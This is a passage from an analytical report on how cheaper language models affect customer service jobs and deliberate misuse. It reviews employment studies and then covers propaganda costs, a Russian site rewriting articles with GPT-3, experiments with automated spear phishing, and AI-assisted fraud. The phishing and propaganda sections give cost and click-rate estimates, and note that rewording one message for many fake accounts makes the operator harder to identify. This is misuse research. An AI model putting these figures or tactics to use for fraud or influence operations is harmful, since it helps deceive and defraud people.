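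In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. A bot can settle some calls without reducing the work left for people. If it settles 8% of calls while the total grows by 10%, staff have about 1% more calls to answer.

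Companies' stated reasons for job cuts also need careful reading. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024, since updated) includes Uber, which announced a 10% cut in customer service jobs. Uber said it wanted to "embrace AI", but also to simplify its operations and have people work together in person. An outsider can't tell how many of the jobs Uber would have cut without the technology.

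Virgin Media O2 made separate decisions in the autumn of 2026 that could easily be mistaken for one. The company already had a tool called Lumi that listens to calls and prompts advisers. On 24 September it added a voice agent that talks to customers itself, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. The agent, built with the AI company Sierra, takes only routine calls about broadband faults. Jackson's *Virgin Media O2 UK launch a new AI voice agent* (2026) reports that these are a small proportion of all calls and that customers with more complex problems can still reach a person.

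Two weeks later, the company set up a team of 150 people in Newcastle to deal with repeat calls. Jackson (2026), in *Virgin Media O2 create new team in Newcastle*, reports that an internal review had traced about half of these calls to a few groups, including vulnerable customers and people with long-running, complicated problems. These customers need an adviser who knows their case and has time for them, and a voice agent for routine faults can't replace that adviser. EconoTimes noted that the company had published no results from the voice agent by 24 October.

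Then, on 3 November, Virgin Media O2 announced that it would cut staff costs by about 30% and use AI to automate more of its operations. Most of the cuts will fall on jobs that don't involve customers, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 announces £800m cost-cutting plan with major workforce reductions*, so they don't show that the voice agent is replacing the help desk. The company was also short of money. Le Maistre (2026), in *Virgin Media O2 cuts costs, revamps fibre plans*, describes falling revenue and earnings, heavy debts and strong competition.

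### Will an AI resolution cost more than a person?

In a January press release, the research company Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of resolving a request with generative AI will rise above $3 by 2030, more than the cost of using many offshore human agents who serve consumers. It expects data centres to cost more, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and harder requests to use more tokens and require expensive specialists.

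The comparison with offshore staff matters because a model saves money only if C is less than h. This requires the model's cost per resolution, m ÷ r, to be less than h, the cost of a contact handled by a person. At a resolution rate of 50%, $3 per resolution means $1.50 per contact. A company whose human contacts cost $6 would save money, since C would be $4.50. One that pays $2.50 per contact offshore would lose money, since C would be $2.75.

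At Sonnet 5's prices, each contact would have to use 15 times as many tokens as in the example above for running costs alone to reach $1.50. If the price of a model of a given quality keeps falling several-fold a year, it would need even more. That seems unlikely for routine questions but more plausible for long cases in which an agent searches several systems and takes many steps. Subsidies may well end, but competition from companies that host open-weight models limits how far prices for models of ordinary quality can rise.

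The forecast is easier to defend if most of the cost lies outside the model. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark points to the costs of the software that coordinates the steps, the retrieval of company records and the controls that keep the system within the rules. Cheaper tokens do little to reduce these costs. Clark also argues that companies should consider the value of each interaction as well as its cost.

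Miller, in *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, blames vendors and how they sell their products, rather than the technology itself. He works for Sabio, a contact center services company, so he has an interest in keeping customers keen on automation. Still, the gap between running costs and vendor prices supports part of his argument. If vendors charge several times what the model costs to run, a buyer can pay more per resolution even as inference gets cheaper.

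Gartner also predicts that by 2028, rules giving customers a right to talk to a person will increase the number of contacts that staff handle by 30%. In the example, that would raise the share of contacts reaching staff from 50% to 65% and the average cost per contact from $3.10 to $4.00. Cheaper tokens could not offset this 90-cent increase, because the model accounts for only 10 cents of the cost. Gartner (2025) had earlier predicted that none of the 500 largest American companies will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. That could easily come true even if many help-desk jobs disappear, because a company that kept a single adviser would not have eliminated human service.

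## What has happened to customer service jobs

Company announcements can't show whether customer service work is shrinking overall, because a job one company cuts may move to a contractor or another country. Broader counts seem to conflict. One shows worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its peak, while another shows employment still growing in the Philippines, the largest call center employer.

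### Why the world total fell while the Philippine total rose

Global call center employment peaked in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Revelio, a workforce data company, estimates headcount largely from online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarter-end estimates since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

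By contrast, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI job losses in the most exposed economies and industries. Rogelberg recounts that Slok, using data from a Philippine industry association, reported that call center employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. In August, Slok (2026) added that unemployment was near 5% in the Philippines and near 6% in India, well below 2021 levels in both countries.

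| | Global estimate | Philippine figure |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | People in call center roles | Jobs in the outsourcing industry |
| Source | Mainly online profiles | Industry association |
| Period | 2009 to about mid-2026 | 2016 to 2025 |
| Result | 5.3% below the December 2023 peak | Nearly doubled, to 2 million |

The figures conflict in large part because they cover different jobs. The 2 million almost certainly covers all outsourcing, including IT and back-office work. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives about 1.9 million for the whole information technology and business process industry in 2025. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a narrower figure of about 1.6 million for contact centers and business process management in 2024, which still includes more than customer service. The wider industry could keep growing while the number of people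 who answer customers stayed the same.

Relocation may explain some of the rest. Philippine employment can rise while the world total falls if companies move work there from rich countries. For example, if a country with a fifth of all call center jobs gains 10% and the others lose 9%, the total falls by about 5%. But relocation can't be the whole explanation. Revelio also found that in middle-income countries, call center headcount moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

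Slok's unemployment rates add little evidence because the 2 million outsourcing jobs are only about 4% of the Philippine labour force of roughly 50 million. If the industry lost 5% of its jobs and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The comparison also starts in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping unemployment high.

Revelio's estimate has weaknesses too. Many call center workers have no online profile, and others take months to update theirs, so the latest readings depend on how well the company corrects for the delay. Still, it counts the right jobs, and other sources support the direction of the change in rich countries. The number of American customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the most recent official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. In August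 the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, including call centers. The slowdown was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to 이 (2026), *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* ("New recruits and call centers are at risk").

### What managers say they have done

Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of them said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size and the others had kept their staff constant, the total cut would be about 3.5%. This figure is rough, because a few very large employers could change it a lot, but it is of the same order as the fall in Revelio's estimate.

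The share of companies making cuts has barely changed. In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer service leaders told Gartner (2025) that they had reduced agent numbers because of AI, while 55% reported stable staffing and more customers. When a company handles more work with the same staff, AI may be doing work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do.

Most of the methods leaders described in 2026 avoid dismissals. A hiring freeze was in place at 45% of organisations, 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, and only 20% were using forced cuts. A hiring freeze reduces staff quickly in this industry because so many people leave. Annual turnover at American contact centers is 30% to 45%, according to Contact Center Pipeline. If 35% of agents leave in a year and the company replaces half of them, its staff shrinks by 17.5% without layoffs.

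In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 63% of service leaders were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left, three times the share who later said they had cut staff because of AI. The two findings may be consistent, because a manager who leaves a post empty may not count that as a cut, or may have reasons other than AI for doing so. In the April survey, 31% had made or planned AI-driven frontline layoffs by early 2027, though some of those plans may never go ahead.

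All these figures come from managers' own reports. As with company announcements, outsiders can't check what would have happened without AI, and managers may attribute too much or too little to it.

In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired staff after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner treats this as early support for its February forecast that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027 (Gartner, 2026). Gartner may be right, but the published figures don't show whether all the earlier reductions were due to AI, or how many of the lost jobs came back, since a company that cut 200 agents and rehired ten would count as having rehired.

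### What the employment studies found

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

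Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. The young workers in exposed jobs were therefore 19% below where they would have been if they had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Companies had mainly hired fewer young people, rather than losing more of the young people they already employed.

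By July 2025, employment of customer service workers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 11% below its November 2022 peak, according to ADP Research. Employment of older customer service workers held steady or grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. Three of their own checks support that caution:

- They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations directly with the least exposed. Employment of young workers had fallen 18 percentage points behind, but only 9 points behind after adjustment for the share of workers with a college degree. The smaller figure is right if something else hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It is too small if AI harms them precisely because it can do what they learned at college.
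- The most exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022 they were roughly back to their earlier relative position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal.
- A national survey, the American Community Survey, shows a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024 it was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and public administration.

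In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on jobs. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from a Stanford institute, adoption changed how people spent their working time but not their employment, hours or earnings. This is good evidence about early chatbots. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents that could handle a whole call were common, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

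In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*). It found no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. Both results concern exposed occupations in general, not customer service alone.

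These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hiring of beginners can drop sharply while total employment barely changes, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. An 11% fall in their numbers would lower the total by only about 1%. The decline seems to have gone further in customer service than in most work exposed to AI, since total employment there has fallen too.

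### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and offshoring

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs usually make companies hire less. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to decline after rates started rising but before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers went from 17.9 points to 17.8. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not suit office jobs well.

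Timing is a better argument against interest rates as the main cause. The gap for young workers kept widening after rates peaked, and global call center headcount didn't peak until December 2023. SIEPR adds that in later results with more controls, the fall for entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024. By then AI was a more plausible cause, because the models had improved and more companies were using them.

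Another possible cause is a correction after the pandemic. Many companies hired extra staff when their customers moved online, and later found they had too many. This could explain a fall in 2023 or 2024, but it is harder to see why such a correction would still be speeding up in 2026.

Offshoring can explain a loss of jobs in the United States or Britain, but it can't by itself explain a fall in the world total. It can also hide the effect of AI. A Philippine call center that automates a tenth of its work may still add jobs if American companies send it enough new work.

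Revelio's comparison with other office work helps to rule out causes that affect a whole country, such as a recession. So does comparing job postings in the United States, where customer service postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level while postings overall are above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Neither comparison rules out causes specific to customer service. For example, better websites and apps let customers change a booking or return a parcel without contacting anyone, and many of these use no language model.

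AI has probably caused part of the decline in customer service work since 2024, but no available estimate shows how large that part is.

### Is it the price of AI or its ability?

None of these studies separates the effect of AI's price from the effect of its ability, and both changed over the period they cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by what models can do or by what people use them for. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, regardless of what the chatbots cost.

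*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers 41 countries. It divides the effect of AI adoption on labour demand into a gain in the whole firm's productivity and a change in the tasks left for each type of worker. Lower prices and better models could each contribute to both parts.

OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 might allow a proper test of how cheaper models affect customer service jobs. Researchers could compare staffing at help desks that already used Luna with staffing at similar ones that used a model whose price stayed the same. They would need to know which model each company used, and companies rarely publish that.

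The indirect evidence suggests that a model's ability matters more than its price. The online essay *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and at pennies with an AI agent, so a cheaper model would save little more, as in the earlier help-desk example. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, says companies end up rehiring when AI can't handle the volume or complexity of work they expected. A cheaper version of the same model would have failed in the same way.

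Price may still matter where wages are low. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the leaders in Gartner's 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. Poor performance or the cost of the surrounding software could explain this.

### Who loses the work and where they go

Hiring freezes hurt young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. An experienced agent may keep a job for years after the company stops hiring beginners. The loss is also hard to see because layoff figures don't include people who were never hired.

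Women are more exposed than men. Most contact center agents are apparently women (Contact Center Pipeline, 2025). In the ADP data, average employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men, because more of the women worked in exposed jobs that were shrinking. In the Philippines, International Monetary Fund researchers estimated that outsourcing, and call centers in particular, had the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement. The most exposed workers were women in well-paid service roles (The Manila Times, 2026). The Philippine findings are estimates of risk and don't show how many jobs have been lost.

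The jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in poorer countries, according to an International Labour Organization working paper that Revelio cites. But many of them are the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people have reached stable, decent work. Someone who loses such a job in a rich country can more easily find another office job.

The Philippines is also vulnerable because about 75% of its contact center clients are American, so decisions in American head offices can quickly affect employment in Manila. There is little sign of a sudden collapse so far. A World Bank report covered by Manila Bulletin found that two-thirds of Philippine firms exporting digital services were introducing AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs change.

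Revelio also tracked where former call center workers in middle-income countries went. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping business customers get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Better-paid office work in these countries is still growing, so the difficulty seems to be getting into it. These figures may understate the problem, because people who lose a job and don't find another often leave their online profile unchanged.

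### Forecasts

Forecasts range from a slow decline to near-total replacement. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which sells the models that would replace human agents, has said that customer support will be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by about 5% between 2024 and 2034. A consultancy that helps companies choose call center sites writes in Contact Center Pipeline that a fall of nearly 10% is more likely. The official projection looks cautious, because employment has already fallen by 3.7% since 2023, and at that pace the decline would exceed 5% well before 2034.

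Simple AI, a company that sells AI phone agents, makes a bolder claim in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*. It cites CMP Research's count of 2,595,750 frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, which is below the bureau's projection for 2034. But that count is also more than 150,000 below the official figure in Contact Center Pipeline, which suggests that the two counts include different workers. Comparing CMP's count with the bureau's projection means little unless both use the same definition.

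Forrester expects customer service job postings to decline further and notes that pay growth has stagnated since May 2025. High turnover still creates many openings even as the occupation shrinks. The site consultancy expects American contact centers to need over 750,000 replacement workers a year, though hiring freezes could lower that number considerably.

### Disclosure, the right to a person and retraining

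Governments have begun to ask companies whether AI is behind their job cuts. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor. The bill also covers posts that companies leave unfilled because of AI. This matters because a rule limited to layoffs would miss most of the methods that managers described to Gartner. Both measures depend on companies giving the true reason.

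Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. As introduced, the bill would require companies to give 120 days' notice before moving call center work abroad. Customers could ask where an agent is and whether they are dealing with AI, and could request a transfer to a person in the United States. If the bill worked as intended, it would protect American jobs partly by taking work from people in the Philippines and India.

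Europe has gone further in giving customers a right to reach a person. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that guarantees customers of large companies this right and gives the companies a year to adapt. Since June 2026, an EU directive has let consumers who buy financial services online ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.

In a survey of 3,566 customers for Gartner's *Customers Want Access to Human Agents From Companies Using GenAI* (2026), 87% said the option to reach a human agent was essential, although half also said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier. The right to reach one will save some jobs, but perhaps not many, because a company may be able to comply by using a small team or one based abroad.

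The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, and argues that restoring that power is the best protection against AI. The institute is an American think tank with close ties to trade unions. Stronger unions could negotiate over how a company introduces AI and who gets retrained, but they could do less for people the company never hires.

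The evidence on retraining is moderately encouraging. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examined 1.6 million periods of training in American public programmes from 2012 to 2023. It compared trainees from AI-exposed occupations with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the exposed workers' earnings, but by about a quarter less than it raised those of workers from less exposed jobs. Those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

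Nearly all of that training happened before companies began to automate customer service with language models, so the jobs that people retrained for may now be harder to get. Firms in the Philippines told the World Bank that they need help with retraining quickly, but a course that raised earnings in the United States may not do so where there are fewer well-paid office jobs to move into.

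## Deliberate misuse: spam, fraud and propaganda

Cheaper text leads to more misuse only if the cost of writing was limiting misuse. When GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, researchers could only guess whether it was. They can now draw on experiments, records of how criminals and propagandists use language models, and fraud statistics.

### What researchers feared in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI looked for in the meantime.

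OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. It considered three groups who might misuse the model: amateurs, people who could program a tool such as a spambot, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It monitored forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns before. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by May. OpenAI found no clear evidence of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse, though it could not observe state agencies.

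Anyone could download the released versions for free, and even the full model takes up only 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so price probably wasn't what held misusers back. Solaiman and colleagues pointed to quality, because the model still needed a lot of human oversight to produce consistently convincing messages. They also expected that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people misuse the model.

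GPT-3 wrote better text, which revived the argument about cost. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports an October 2020 discussion in which some participants thought human labour might still be cheaper for producing disinformation, while others thought automation would be far cheaper. They agreed that someone should study the economics. One participant suggested that platforms might become unable to recognise disinformation from its text and have to rely on metadata, such as the time and location of posts.

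### What a usable propaganda post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, took up that question for short social media posts. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda companies, he estimated that a writer earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts in that time. On average, a post cost about 44 cents. If a model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects them, the cost becomes:

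cost per usable post = (generation + review) ÷ usable share

Suppose a draft costs 1 cent to generate and 25 cents to review, and half the drafts are usable. Each usable post then costs 52 cents, more than Musser's average for a human writer. If generation becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to about 50 cents, because generation made up only about 4% of the original cost. A better model would lower the cost much more. If 75% of its drafts were usable at the original price, each usable post would cost about 35 cents.

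The result changes if a second model does the reviewing. At 1 cent per review, and with the same share of posts usable, each usable post costs 4 cents, and a tenfold fall in price cuts that to 0.4 cents. Running costs therefore matter most to a fully automated operation. Musser thinks full automation could already work where the aim is to distract and the quality of individual posts hardly matters.

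Review is cheaper in his own estimates than in this example, because he assumes that people check a draft two to ten times faster than they write a post. He ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from his ranges. On average, a model started to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable drafts would cut writing costs by about two-thirds and save $3 million over ten million posts, though the interval for that saving runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

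None of these results depended much on the price of generation. Musser assumed that generating a post costs 0.06 to 2.4 cents. At the current price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a 40-token post costs about 0.005 cents, far below his range, but the total cost hardly changes if people still review every post.

His wage figures come from a handful of reports, nearly all about Russia. The model also leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience, which he says may be higher than the cost of writing. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting the cost of writing by two-thirds lowers the total by only 13%.

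### A Russian site before and after it adopted a language model

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were probably filler to make the site look genuine when it published invented stories. One claimed that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it.

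Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from a few websites almost word for word. On 20 September they began to use GPT-3 to rewrite articles from a wider range of sources. Some of the published articles still contained notes from the model, which revealed its use. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares 22,889 articles from before and after the change.

Daily output rose 2.4-fold from the busier part of the earlier period, which the researchers used as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. The range of topics also widened. To measure persuasion, they had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and say how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. The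 method follows an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, which also found that propaganda written by a model could persuade.

Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time, such as their staff, and they don't know what the articles cost. The model's abilities probably increased output by giving the operators more material to use. It could translate Russian state media, give neutral reports the desired slant and score articles to help choose which ones to publish. Cheaper writing is an unlikely explanation, since copying an article costs even less than having a model rewrite it.

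The survey shows that the articles could persuade people who read them, but not how many people read the additional articles. Influence may therefore have risen much less than output, which rose 2.4-fold.

### Phishing experiments

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing information. Writing a generic email costs almost nothing per recipient, because the sender can copy it to a million people. A language model could save far more on personal emails, which need new text each time.

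*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier et al., 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an established method. A year later the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person could correct the model.

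With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the model and the experts. The model also had an advantage because it wrote to each person individually, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The participants had signed up at universities to receive what they thought were marketing emails, so they were probably less suspicious than usual.

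An automated phishing email cost about 4 cents, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They observed clicks but no thefts, so they assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to one, a range taken from legitimate marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

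At their middle assumption of 2.35%, an automated email earns $1.72 on average. The model and other fixed costs come to 5 cents, and one minute of the attacker's time costs 58 cents at American wages, leaving a profit of $1.09. A model ten times cheaper would add less than 4 cents to that profit. Nearly all the gain from automation comes from replacing half an hour of work, and the models of 2024 were already cheap enough for that.

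A much larger field test gives a different picture. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless imitations to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. These were the click rates:

| Type of email | Written by a model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone | 3.7% | 4.1% |
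| Personalized | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Using a model brought no advantage for generic emails, which suggests that cheaper models do little for ordinary mass phishing. People wrote far more effective personal emails than the model did. Only 100 recipients got a personal email written by a person, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The choice of models may partly explain why these results differ from those of the 2024 experiment, since Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models and the 2024 experiment used some of the best commercial models of its time.

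Even so, clicks cost less with the model. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. The people needed about seven minutes per email, which comes to about $2.70 per click at $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used.

The price of the model matters more here than in the 2024 experiment, because each email earns less. With a 10% click rate and the lowest assumed share of clicks that pay off, an email earns about 8 cents. Cutting the model's cost from 3 cents to 0.3 cents per email would then raise the margin by about half, before other expenses. If an email earned 2 cents, the same cut would turn a loss into a profit. Cheaper models are therefore most likely to increase personalized fraud against wary people, because each message to them earns very little.

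### What criminals and the fraud statistics add

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led the men to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers using ChatGPT later pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, judging by what they typed into ChatGPT, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

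The chatbot probably saved wages at the start of the scam, when most targets are unlikely to pay. This is also the stage where the cost of running the model could matter, because each target needs many new messages. But the scammers still paid for advertisements, which OpenAI thinks were a key source of victims, and for staff to extract the money. In a second scam, people posing as lawyers used ChatGPT mainly to translate their messages, so they could defraud people whose language they didn't speak well. This use depends more on the model's ability than on its price.

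The FBI reported AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). Most of those losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts confirmed AI-assisted losses at $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

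Total reported losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion. Complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Even if every AI-related loss had been new that year, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase in losses.

The true share could be considerably higher. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. But a complaint can mention AI even if the fraud would have been possible without it, and the category isn't limited to text. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the statistics can't show whether AI-related fraud rose as models got cheaper.

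### Is writing the bottleneck?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that additional misinformation would mostly go unread, because the internet already held far more than anyone could read and people's attention and demand for it were limited. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, similarly said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* in 2024 that AI increases the volume of propaganda but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution.

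Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election fits this argument. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That is two or three items per person per week, while Musser's slowest writers produced five posts an hour. If the staff and output figures cover the same people, writing can't have taken up much of their time.

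OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least successful, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The six posts cost practically the same to write, so the difference in views came mostly from who posted them.

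Cheaper language models could still help propagandists build an audience. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines campaigns that repeat one message across many accounts. Repetition works partly because people tend to believe claims they have seen before. Propagandists used to paste the same text everywhere, which made their accounts easier to identify. A model can reword the message for each account, making one operator look like many independent people.

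The automated accounts that investigators have caught so far have rarely attracted much attention. OpenAI's February report describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found from the operation's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had more than four views. The operators themselves reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reports that a campaign against American data centres, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), got the lowest of six impact ratings. A more elaborate Russian campaign built around a fake think tank also seems to have reached relatively few people (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

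The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were more successful. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone viewed, liked or answered them.

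The Russian operation set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to bring official denials. OpenAI rated it 5 out of 6, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2 (Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024)). But the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, so the high rating is weak evidence of the power of generated propaganda.

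The Iranian case does show a weakness in the distribution argument. A well-written article can persuade an editor to publish it, and it then reaches the publication's readers. But this takes only a small amount of good text. A hundred articles of 1,500 tokens each would cost $4.50 even at GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, so a further price cut would make no difference to such an operation.

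OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it catches, nearly all of them through its own service, so a careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may never appear in them. The argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier holds up well for posts on public feeds, but there is less evidence about private conversations, where a model can answer each person individually.

### What account bans achieve

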